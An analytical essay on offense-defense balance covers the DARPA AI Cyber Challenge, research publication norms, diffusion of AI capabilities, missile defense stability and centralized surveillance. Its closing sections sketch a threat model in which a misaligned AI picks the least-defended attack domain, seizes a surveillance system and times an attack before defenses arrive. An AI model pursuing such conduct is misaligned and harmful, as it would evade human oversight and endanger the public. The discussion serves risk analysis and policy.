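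Safer languages are a good target for research because they remove flaws without giving attackers a new way to find them, and they may save developers enough work to make up for the effort of adopting them. Vander Stoep reports that Android developers spend about 25 percent less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. These comparisons cover changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, although the teams that chose Rust may have had easier projects.

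Some old code is too hard to replace all at once. Phone modems run decades of code, much of it secret, and in *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks*, Jacobs considers a full rewrite unrealistic in the near term. Google used Rust for one exposed part of the Pixel 10's modem, which reads the internet address data the phone receives. Replacing the most exposed code first can bring some of the benefit early, but it leaves any flaws in the rest of the modem in place.

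### The AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, the US defense research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, which offered prizes for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws.

The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Early reports gave lower percentages because DARPA had mistakenly counted 70 planted flaws. The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

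The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches. CyberScoop reported that all 11 patches were for Java programs and that the systems patched none of the six real flaws in C. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later analyzed the competition's records in *SoK* and counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, much less than the cost per repaired flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, a judgment about a reported flaw, or a set of linked findings. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and AI models, which implies about 2,400 successful tasks, many of them presumably duplicates. They patched 43 planted flaws, at an average of about $8,300 each, excluding the salaries of the people who built the systems.

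To see how much the new systems added, Zhang and colleagues tested the same programs with fuzzing, a standard automated method that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it crash. Under ideal conditions, fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The teams' systems found 22 that fuzzing missed, mostly because AI models could read the code and work out which inputs would reach a flaw. This comparison is better evidence of what AI contributed than the total of 54.

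Repairs were less reliable. Zhang and colleagues also gave two simple AI coding agents proof of each flaw and asked for patches. Human reviewers rejected 38 percent of one agent's patches and 46 percent of the other's, even though all had passed the automatic tests. Some rejected patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. In the competition, the two highest-scoring teams' systems got about 80 percent of their patches right, while two other teams' systems got less than a third right. A wrong patch can be worse than none if it convinces people the flaw is gone.

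It is hard to say how much of this progress the prizes caused. Between the 2024 semifinal and the final, the share of planted flaws that the systems found rose from 37 to 86 percent. But commercial AI models improved over the same year, the test programs changed, and the organizers relaxed limits on the teams' computing setups. No comparison group shows what the same researchers would have done without the contest.

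The contest also tested only defenders. All seven teams agreed to release their systems publicly, but nobody measured how much the tools would help an attacker search for flaws. It is therefore unclear whether they improve the return on defense more than the return on attack.

The competition shortened one part of the defense lag, the time needed to write a patch. Health care organizations take 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to an official at ARPA-H, the US health research agency that partnered with DARPA on the contest, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Writing each patch two weeks sooner would cut the health care figure by about 3 percent. Tools that check whether a patch is safe to install might save more time, because hospitals and utilities often struggle to test patches on their unusual equipment.

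### When publication helps defenders

Researchers also affect the balance through what they publish. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether a piece of research does more to help people cause harm or to help others prevent it. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early AI model that wrote convincing text, in 2019. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish flaws after giving the developer time to fix them.

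Publication helps attackers only if they can use the research and would not have obtained it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that the people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", with enough skill to apply a discovery but not enough to make it. The table illustrates this with made-up numbers.

| Potential attacker | Could use the method if published | Would obtain it anyway | Gain from publication |
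|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 0% | 5 points |
| Trained specialist | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| Leading research team | 100% | 90% | 10 points |

How research is published can change these numbers. Ready-to-use code mainly helps people with little skill, since experts could write their own. Publishing a trained AI model helps people who understand the research but can't afford the computing power to train one.

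The same two conditions apply to defenders, but they also need a solution that works and a practical way to deliver it. Software flaws often meet both requirements, because a developer can write a patch in weeks and send it out over the internet. Other discoveries do not:

- In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, building by building.
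- Research on making a virus gives defenders little benefit if nobody can develop a vaccine against it.
- A design for a centrifuge that enriches uranium helps a country make nuclear weapons but does not help anyone build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argue that AI research often resembles these cases more than it resembles software flaws. For example, criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. The attack works because people recognize each other by voice, a useful habit that no software update can change. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication probably makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, although they leave out its other benefits, such as faster science.

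Their optimism about software now needs qualification. They assumed that patches reach users easily, but many organizations install patches too slowly to benefit from publication.

Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else would soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument for individual decisions and say researchers should ask what policy they would want their whole field to follow. This is a sensible way to set norms, since otherwise every researcher could use the same excuse. It is less helpful to someone who knows that a rival will publish next month regardless of the norm. Holding back would then delay the result by only a month, which matters only if defenders can use the time.

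### How long a technical lead protects others

Access to AI also spreads when nobody publishes anything, because training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, halving roughly every six months (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

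Better chips and better algorithms both lower the cost of a given level of AI performance. More people can then afford that level, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Everyone can also get better performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach new capabilities first and stay ahead while older capabilities spread.

If training costs halve every $h$ years, a leader that spends $I_L$ reaches a capability ahead of a follower that spends $I_F$ by

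$$h\log_2\left(\frac{I_L}{I_F}\right)$$

years. With costs halving every six months, a developer that spends $100 million is about 20 months ahead of one that spends $10 million and 40 months ahead of one that spends $1 million. If the leader spends $1 billion instead, its lead over the $10 million developer grows to 40 months. But the extra 20 months come from reaching the capability sooner, not from delaying the follower.

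Leaders could use their lead to protect others, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, as Anthropic attempted with Project Glasswing. The lead has to last longer than it takes to build and deploy the defense. If that takes 30 months, a 20-month lead leaves people exposed for 10 months.

The formula assumes that followers train their own models. But the lead can be much shorter, because some developers publish the weights of advanced models and thieves may steal others. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that downloadable models are only months behind the best ones in hacking skill. That may be enough time to patch a browser that updates automatically, but an average health care organization would need about 16 months to install a patch.

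A lead can also stop growing or lose its value. Once a model does a task almost perfectly, further improvements add little and followers catch up. The leader can still run more copies of its model, which helps if defense depends on searching more code but may not if the problem itself favors attack. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. They conclude that governments should watch for such capabilities and prepare to restrict them early.

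### Why defensive research is undersupplied

A company that develops a defense usually collects only a small part of the defense's value. Suppose a tool costs $10 million to develop and would save each of 1,000 companies $50,000. The total benefit is $50 million, but no single company has a reason to fund the tool. The developer could sell it, but competitors can copy the idea, and a price high enough to recover the cost may keep some companies from using it.

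Medicine has similar problems. Moulange calls it a market failure that the drug company GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years on a tuberculosis vaccine and then largely shelved it in favor of a shingles vaccine based on the same technology.

Buyers also struggle to tell whether a defense has worked. Suppose a product cuts a company's chance of a serious breach from 2 percent to 1 percent a year. After ten years, about 82 percent of companies without the product and 90 percent of those with it will have had no serious breach. Most buyers would see no serious breach either way, so sellers of useless products can stay in business alongside sellers of good ones.

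Academic researchers face different incentives. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.1 to 1 among papers from security conferences and journals and 1.12 to 1 among papers from AI venues.

Zhang attributes the gap partly to different standards of proof. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favorable conditions. Reviewers expect a defense to work on many models, withstand attackers who adapt to it, and leave the model useful. A defense loses much of its value if a later paper breaks it, but an attack can remain an important discovery even after developers fix the weakness.

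The counts are better evidence of how much researchers publish on attack and defense than of which is more prestigious. Some of the reviews were about a particular kind of attack, and one cited 34 times as many attack papers as defense papers. Zhang does not compare acceptance rates, so there may be more attack papers because researchers submit more of them. Companies also keep many defenses secret, which makes the published record look more one-sided than security work actually is. Attack research can help defenders by showing them what to fix, so equal numbers would not necessarily be better.

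### Subsidies, advance purchases and early access

Subsidies can pay for work whose benefits the developer cannot collect. After the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important software. By March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They continued to find flaws after the payments ended. The subsidy may have started work that now supports itself, or paid for some work that would have happened anyway.

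DARPA left $570,000 of the money unspent, which suggests funding was not the only limit. Theori, the team that finished third, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators did not understand how the tools would work on their systems, some thought their own staff were sufficient, and others could not get permission. A subsidy for testing and installing patches might remove these obstacles, but paying researchers to find more flaws would not.

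In an advance purchase, a buyer promises to pay for a product that does not yet exist if it meets an agreed standard. Suppose a vaccine costs $300 million to develop and has a one in five chance of working. The developer breaks even on average only if a successful vaccine earns $1.5 billion above production costs. A government could promise to buy 300 million doses at $5 per dose above production costs, and would pay nothing if the vaccine failed.

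A contract that pays on delivery suits a known disease such as tuberculosis, because the buyer can specify what the vaccine must do. Such a contract is harder to write for a vaccine against an unidentified pathogen, though a government could use one for respirators or air-cleaning equipment with measurable performance. Payment on delivery also gives the developer a reason to plan for manufacturing, which a research grant may not.

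Early access gives defenders a new tool before potential attackers can get it. Moulange wants biodefense scientists to get the best AI models first, and says that many of them now get access late or only to weaker versions. Under this proposal, developers would let these scientists try prototypes to find out what the scientists need and to teach them to use the tool.

Giving defenders early access mainly reduces the defense lag, and how much it helps depends on how quickly they can act. A six-month head start does little for a laboratory that needs eight months to get approval for new software. Wider early access also creates more opportunities for theft or misuse, so developers have to weigh each new user's contribution to defense against that risk. Early access costs much less than building a new defense, so it is a good first step where trusted users are ready.

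### When defensive research helps attackers

Defensive work can reveal a means of attack. In 2019 researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, an AI model that writes fake news, to study the threat and develop ways to detect such articles. When they used their detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that passed were harder to detect, unless they retrained the detector on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way. Shevlane and Dafoe give this as one reason not to make such detectors freely available.

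Keeping a defense secret reduces this danger but limits who can use or improve the defense. The decision to publish is easier for defenses that would still work if attackers knew every detail, such as a program without memory-safety flaws. A detector that attackers can train against needs tighter control.

Publishing a defense also does little for people who can't install it. Cybernews reports that Google's November 2026 Android update fixed 216 flaws, but that 43.6 percent of active Android devices run versions too old to receive it. Google has not said whether the most serious of these flaws affects those versions, but the component containing it is old enough that it might. Google releases the source code of its fixes within about two days of announcing them, which could help attackers but not the owners of those older devices.

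## When does better defense fail to reduce risk, or increase it?

A defense can work as designed, give attackers no useful information and still leave people in more danger. Missile defense is the best-known example. The US Congress has debated it periodically since the 1950s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025), and some members have argued that it could make the country less safe.

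### When a shield threatens a rival

The Congressional Research Service calls the relationship between nuclear rivals stable when neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. A missile shield can create both incentives by weakening the opposing side's ability to retaliate.

Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 90 percent of the other's. One of them builds a shield that can stop 90 warheads. If its rival attacks first with all 1,000 warheads, 910 still get through. If the country with the shield attacks first, its rival has only 100 warheads left, and 10 get through. The shield therefore does little for its owner unless the owner attacks first. In a crisis, this gives the rival more reason to fear an attack and to fire before it loses its weapons.

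The rival can also build more warheads. To get 100 through the shield after a surprise attack, it would need 190 to survive, and therefore 1,900 in total. If it then struck first, 1,810 warheads would arrive, compared with 1,000 before the shield existed. It would be less dangerous to protect the warheads it already has, for example by moving them to submarines, until 19 percent could survive an attack.

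The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this kind of reasoning in the 1972 *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (the ABM Treaty). In the preamble, they agreed that limits on missile defense would help curb the race in offensive weapons and lower the risk of nuclear war. They gave up nationwide defenses and any system based at sea, in the air or in space. Each could protect its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site per country.

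The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's exception for silos fits Jervis's view that city defenses are offensive between nuclear powers, since interceptors around silos only help a country's own missiles survive to retaliate. The treaty left each country's retaliatory missiles able to reach the other, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*.

President Ronald Reagan wanted to replace this arrangement. In a 1983 speech, excerpted in the Center for History and New Media's *President Reagan Proposes a Missile Defense System*, he called for research to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". This research effort became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Reagan acknowledged that defenses paired with offensive weapons could look aggressive. Soviet leader Yuri Andropov called the plan a bid to disarm his country, according to Time's *Reagan for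 the Defense*.

The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, set two conditions for deploying missile defenses. They had to be able to survive an attack, because otherwise they would be tempting targets for a first strike. They also had to be cheap enough that a rival would gain nothing by adding weapons to overcome them. If a new warhead costs $10 million and stopping it costs $30 million, the rival can offset each improvement in the defense at a third of its cost. This second condition compares the cost of adding one more warhead with the cost of stopping it, so a defense might meet it against a small arsenal but not a large one.

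RAND analysts reached mixed conclusions about whether defenses could be stabilizing. Kent and DeValk (1986), in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, found that highly survivable defenses could protect both superpowers without giving either a great incentive to strike first during the transition. A stable transition became less likely if the defenses were vulnerable, or if both sides left their own forces unprotected while continuing to add weapons that could destroy silos. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide defenses generally made a first strike more tempting. They thought a limited shield might stop accidental or unauthorized launches and attacks by other countries without this effect, but the first phase of the planned US system seemed too large to avoid it.

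The same question now arises for Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that its first stage, due by 2028, would defend against surprise attacks on US leaders and attacks by "rogue" states. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* estimates that a single missile launched by accident could carry five to ten warheads, while an unauthorized attack by one Russian submarine could involve about 100. In the earlier example, a shield sized for the accident would let through at least 90 of the rival's 100 surviving warheads, but one sized for the submarine could stop them all. A limited shield therefore reassures a rival only if the rival expects many more of its weapons to survive than the shield can stop.

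Rivals may also respond to what a shield could become. The general in charge of Golden Dome puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years, but the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system able to do everything in Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. In *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, Lamb and Grego (2026) argue that even an ineffective shield with such ambitious goals will lead rivals to deploy more warheads and new weapons that evade or attack it. They add that intercepting missiles just after launch would make crises faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes.

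Supporters of missile defense reply that rivals are expanding their arsenals anyway. In CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, Clayton Swope and Melissa Dalton note that China has tripled its nuclear arsenal since 2020, and argue that neither China nor Russia wants a stable balance. They think a shield would make both less willing to attack. Peters (2026), in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, argues that mutual vulnerability cannot work among three nuclear peers, because any two together could become able to win by striking the third first.

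The history of arms control partly supports the case for missile defense. In 1985 Soviet officials argued that SDI would force them to build more missiles, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Yet Dodge (2023) points out in *Commemorating the Fortieth Anniversary of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative Speech* that by the end of Reagan's presidency they had signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of nuclear missiles. In 2002 the United States and Russia agreed to further nuclear cuts even as the United States left the ABM Treaty.

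Plans for a shield don't rule out disarmament, but SDI never produced a working system, so the Soviet Union never had to face one. Reactions can also come late. Lamb and Grego report that Vladimir Putin announced new delivery systems in 2018 as a direct response to the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty 16 years earlier. China was expanding its arsenal before Golden Dome, so a shield is not the only reason to build weapons, but we can't infer from this how many more China would build in response to one.

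A partial improvement in defense may be worse than none, even if both sides get it. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. They do worst when offense has an intermediate advantage, because deterrence then requires heavy arming and any wars are larger, longer and more destructive. If offense starts with a very large advantage, a small shift toward defense could therefore leave both states worse off, even though a big shift would help them. The paper's historical examples, such as Napoleonic Europe and the World Wars, illustrate this pattern but can't show how common it is.

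### When a defense against one country helps another

When either of two countries might attack, the pair has two balances. Take a country on an open plain with a neighbor in the mountains. To seize its neighbor's land, the plains country has to spend three times what the neighbor spends on defense, a ratio of 3:1. The mountain country can succeed with a sixth of what the plains country spends on defense, a ratio of 1:6. Multiplying these ratios gives what some call the compound offense-defense balance:

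$$\frac{3}{1} \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

By this measure, offense has the advantage between the two countries. The plains country needs to spend six dollars on defense for each dollar its neighbor spends on attack, but only three dollars on attack for each dollar its neighbor spends on defense. Defense seems to cost the plains country twice as much as attack, so even though it is more exposed, it too may want to strike first.

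That comparison assumes that the neighbor spends the same amount on attack and defense. If it spends $10 billion on each, the plains country needs $60 billion to defend itself and $30 billion to attack. If the neighbor spends $10 billion on defense but only $2 billion on attack, the plains country can defend itself for $12 billion, while an attack still costs $30 billion. The compound balance is 1:2 in both cases, although defense is cheaper than attack in the second.

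Considering both directions of attack is useful, but multiplying their ratios also hides differences between the two countries. Ratios of 1:1 and 1:2 give the same product as 100:1 and 1:200, even though in the second case one country is almost impossible to conquer and the other is almost helpless. A low price also doesn't guarantee that an attack is worthwhile. A government that would gain $20 billion from a conquest has no reason to spend $30 billion on it, unless the attack also removes a threat.

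A defense against one country can also make an attack by another more likely. If the plains country fortifies all its borders, its balance against the mountain country changes from 1:6 to 1:1, and the compound balance changes from 1:2 to 3:1. But a third country might have a highly contagious biological weapon that it has never used because the disease could spread back to its own people. The fortifications would keep travelers from crossing the border, so the third country could attack with less danger to itself.

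If the compound balance with the third country is now 1:50, the geometric mean of the two pairs is $\sqrt{3 \times 0.02}$, or about 1:4. This average correctly indicates a problem, but unrelated pairs of countries can easily distort it. Adding one with a balance of 50:1 raises the average to about 1.4:1, which favors defense, even though the biological danger is the same.

Expected harm is a better test. Suppose a war with the mountain country would kill 1 percent of the population, and the fortifications cut its chance from 2 percent a year to 0.5 percent. Suppose also that a biological attack would kill half the population and has a 0.1 percent chance each year without the fortifications. The fortifications then save lives on average unless they raise that chance to 0.13 percent or more.

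Real fortifications would probably give the third country little protection. If cases double every three days, blocking 99 percent of the crossings that could carry the disease delays its return by only about 20 days. A vaccine is a more realistic concern, because a government that had secretly vaccinated its own people could release a pathogen with much less to fear. Sharing the vaccine with other countries would remove this advantage.

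### When attackers switch targets

Even a defense that provokes nobody may only send attackers to other domains. If five independent domains, such as biology and computer security, each have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^5$, or 22.6 percent. A perfect defense in one domain lowers this to 18.5 percent if the risk in the other four stays the same.

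The benefit of better defense is smaller if the attackers it stops move to the remaining domains. The table assumes that those who move are as dangerous as before.

| Domains with a perfect defense | Total risk if nobody moves | If half of the danger moves | If all of it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 20.6% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 14.3% | 18.5% | 22.6% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 14.3% | 22.6% |

Cutting the risk in each of the five domains from 5 to 4 percent would also bring the total to about 18.5 percent, without making one domain look much more attractive than the others. Measures that limit the damage from many kinds of attack, such as emergency food supplies, may therefore do more good than their modest effect in any one domain suggests.

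How much a defense hurts an attacker depends on the attacker's next-best option. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* compares this to a rise in the price of oil from $100 to $200 a barrel. A plastics manufacturer that can use vegetable oil for $150 instead will never pay $200. If the three cheapest ways to carry out an attack cost $100,000, $150,000 and $400,000, blocking the cheapest raises the attacker's cost by only $50,000. Blocking the second as well adds another $250,000. The first defense is therefore more useful than it looks when judged alone, because blocking the second method would achieve nothing if the cheapest were still available.

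An attacker's skills limit which other attacks they can switch to. A criminal who breaks into one bank's computers can easily try another bank, which is why Bono suspects that companies overspend on protection that redirects attacks to others. But that criminal can't easily switch to making biological viruses, so the last column of the table is too pessimistic for most individual attackers. It may be realistic for a government with many kinds of specialist.

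Some analysts of AI risk go further and claim that defense must hold in every domain that could bring catastrophe, because an attacker who can win in one can ignore the rest. This is true if the attacker can use every method and knows where the defense is weakest. Suppose defenses always work in four domains but fail half the time in a fifth. An attacker who knows this succeeds 50 percent of the time. One who picks a domain at random succeeds 10 percent of the time, and one who has the skills for only one of the four protected domains never succeeds.

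The claim also allows individual defenses to be imperfect. An attack within one domain usually takes several steps, and blocking any necessary step stops it. If three independent layers each stop 80 percent of the attempts that reach them, 0.8 percent get through all three. Layers in one domain don't protect another, so a funder should check for domains with no serious defense before adding a fourth layer to a well-protected one.

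### When the defense requires central power

Some threats may have no defense that ordinary people can operate. If one of Bostrom's black balls were a weapon that no filter, vaccine or software patch could stop, the main option left would be an authority that watches people closely enough to keep anyone from building it. Buterin's condition against central control rules out such surveillance, so d/acc works only if every such weapon has a decentralized defense.

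The authority could abuse its power, and the danger grows the longer it keeps that power. Suppose a surveillance system cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent a year to 0.2 percent, but creates a 0.3 percent chance each year that someone uses it to take permanent control. After ten years, a new defense makes the surveillance unnecessary. Over that decade, the system has lowered the risk of catastrophe from 9.6 to 2.0 percent, a reduction of 7.6 percentage points. The chance of a takeover is about 3 percent if the government dismantles the system at that point, but about 14 percent if the system stays in place for 50 years. If both outcomes are equally terrible, the surveillance reduces the overall danger if it ends after ten years but increases it if it lasts for 50.

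Defenders of centralization argue that a takeover might be tolerable. If advanced AI makes goods extremely cheap, a few rulers with even slight goodwill could give everyone a comfortable life. But people would depend on rulers they could not remove, and would have no remedy if that goodwill ended.

A better answer is to give the authority less power. Testing wastewater can reveal an outbreak without tracking individuals, and screening orders for synthetic DNA affects far fewer people than monitoring everyone's communications. Governments can also divide control, as in Buterin's proposal that three international bodies must all approve the use of industrial AI chips. If each body independently has a 10 percent chance of being taken over by people who would abuse its power, the chance of all three being taken over is only 0.1 percent. But the chance of losing at least one is 27 percent, and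 any one of them could shut the chips down.

### Which threats raise these problems

The table gives a rough judgment of how much each problem matters for four kinds of threat.

| Threat | Defense weakens deterrence | Defense makes attacking safer | Attackers switch targets | Authorities abuse power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attackers | Little | Little | Some | Much |
| Accidents | Indirectly | No | No | Little |
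| Rival states | Much | Some | Much | Some |
| Misaligned AI | Some | Some | Much | Much |

Lone attackers have no nuclear deterrent to protect, and some don't care whether they survive, so vaccines and air filters can protect people from them with little strategic danger. Surveillance is more troubling. Almost anyone could be a lone attacker, so a system designed to find them all would have to watch nearly everyone.

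Making one laboratory safer doesn't shift accidents to another, so safety equipment keeps its full benefit. Inspecting known laboratories also requires much less authority than monitoring a population. But a defense can make accidents more likely if it changes how a rival behaves. If a missile shield leads another country to keep its weapons ready for immediate launch, the risk of an accidental launch rises.

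A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might be able to compare many methods of attack and choose the one that defenses cover least. It might also take over a surveillance system, as Buterin warned, or another central control point. Defenders have some advantages, such as money, public trust and government cooperation, but they usually have to obey laws that a hostile AI can ignore.

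Announcing a defense in advance could also prompt an earlier attack. If an AI's attack would have a 10 percent chance of success today, and the AI expects that to fall to 2 percent once new defenses are ready next year, it has less reason to wait. A state that expects its rival to build a missile shield may face the same choice. Defenders can avoid this problem by deploying their protections before an attack has any realistic chance of success.
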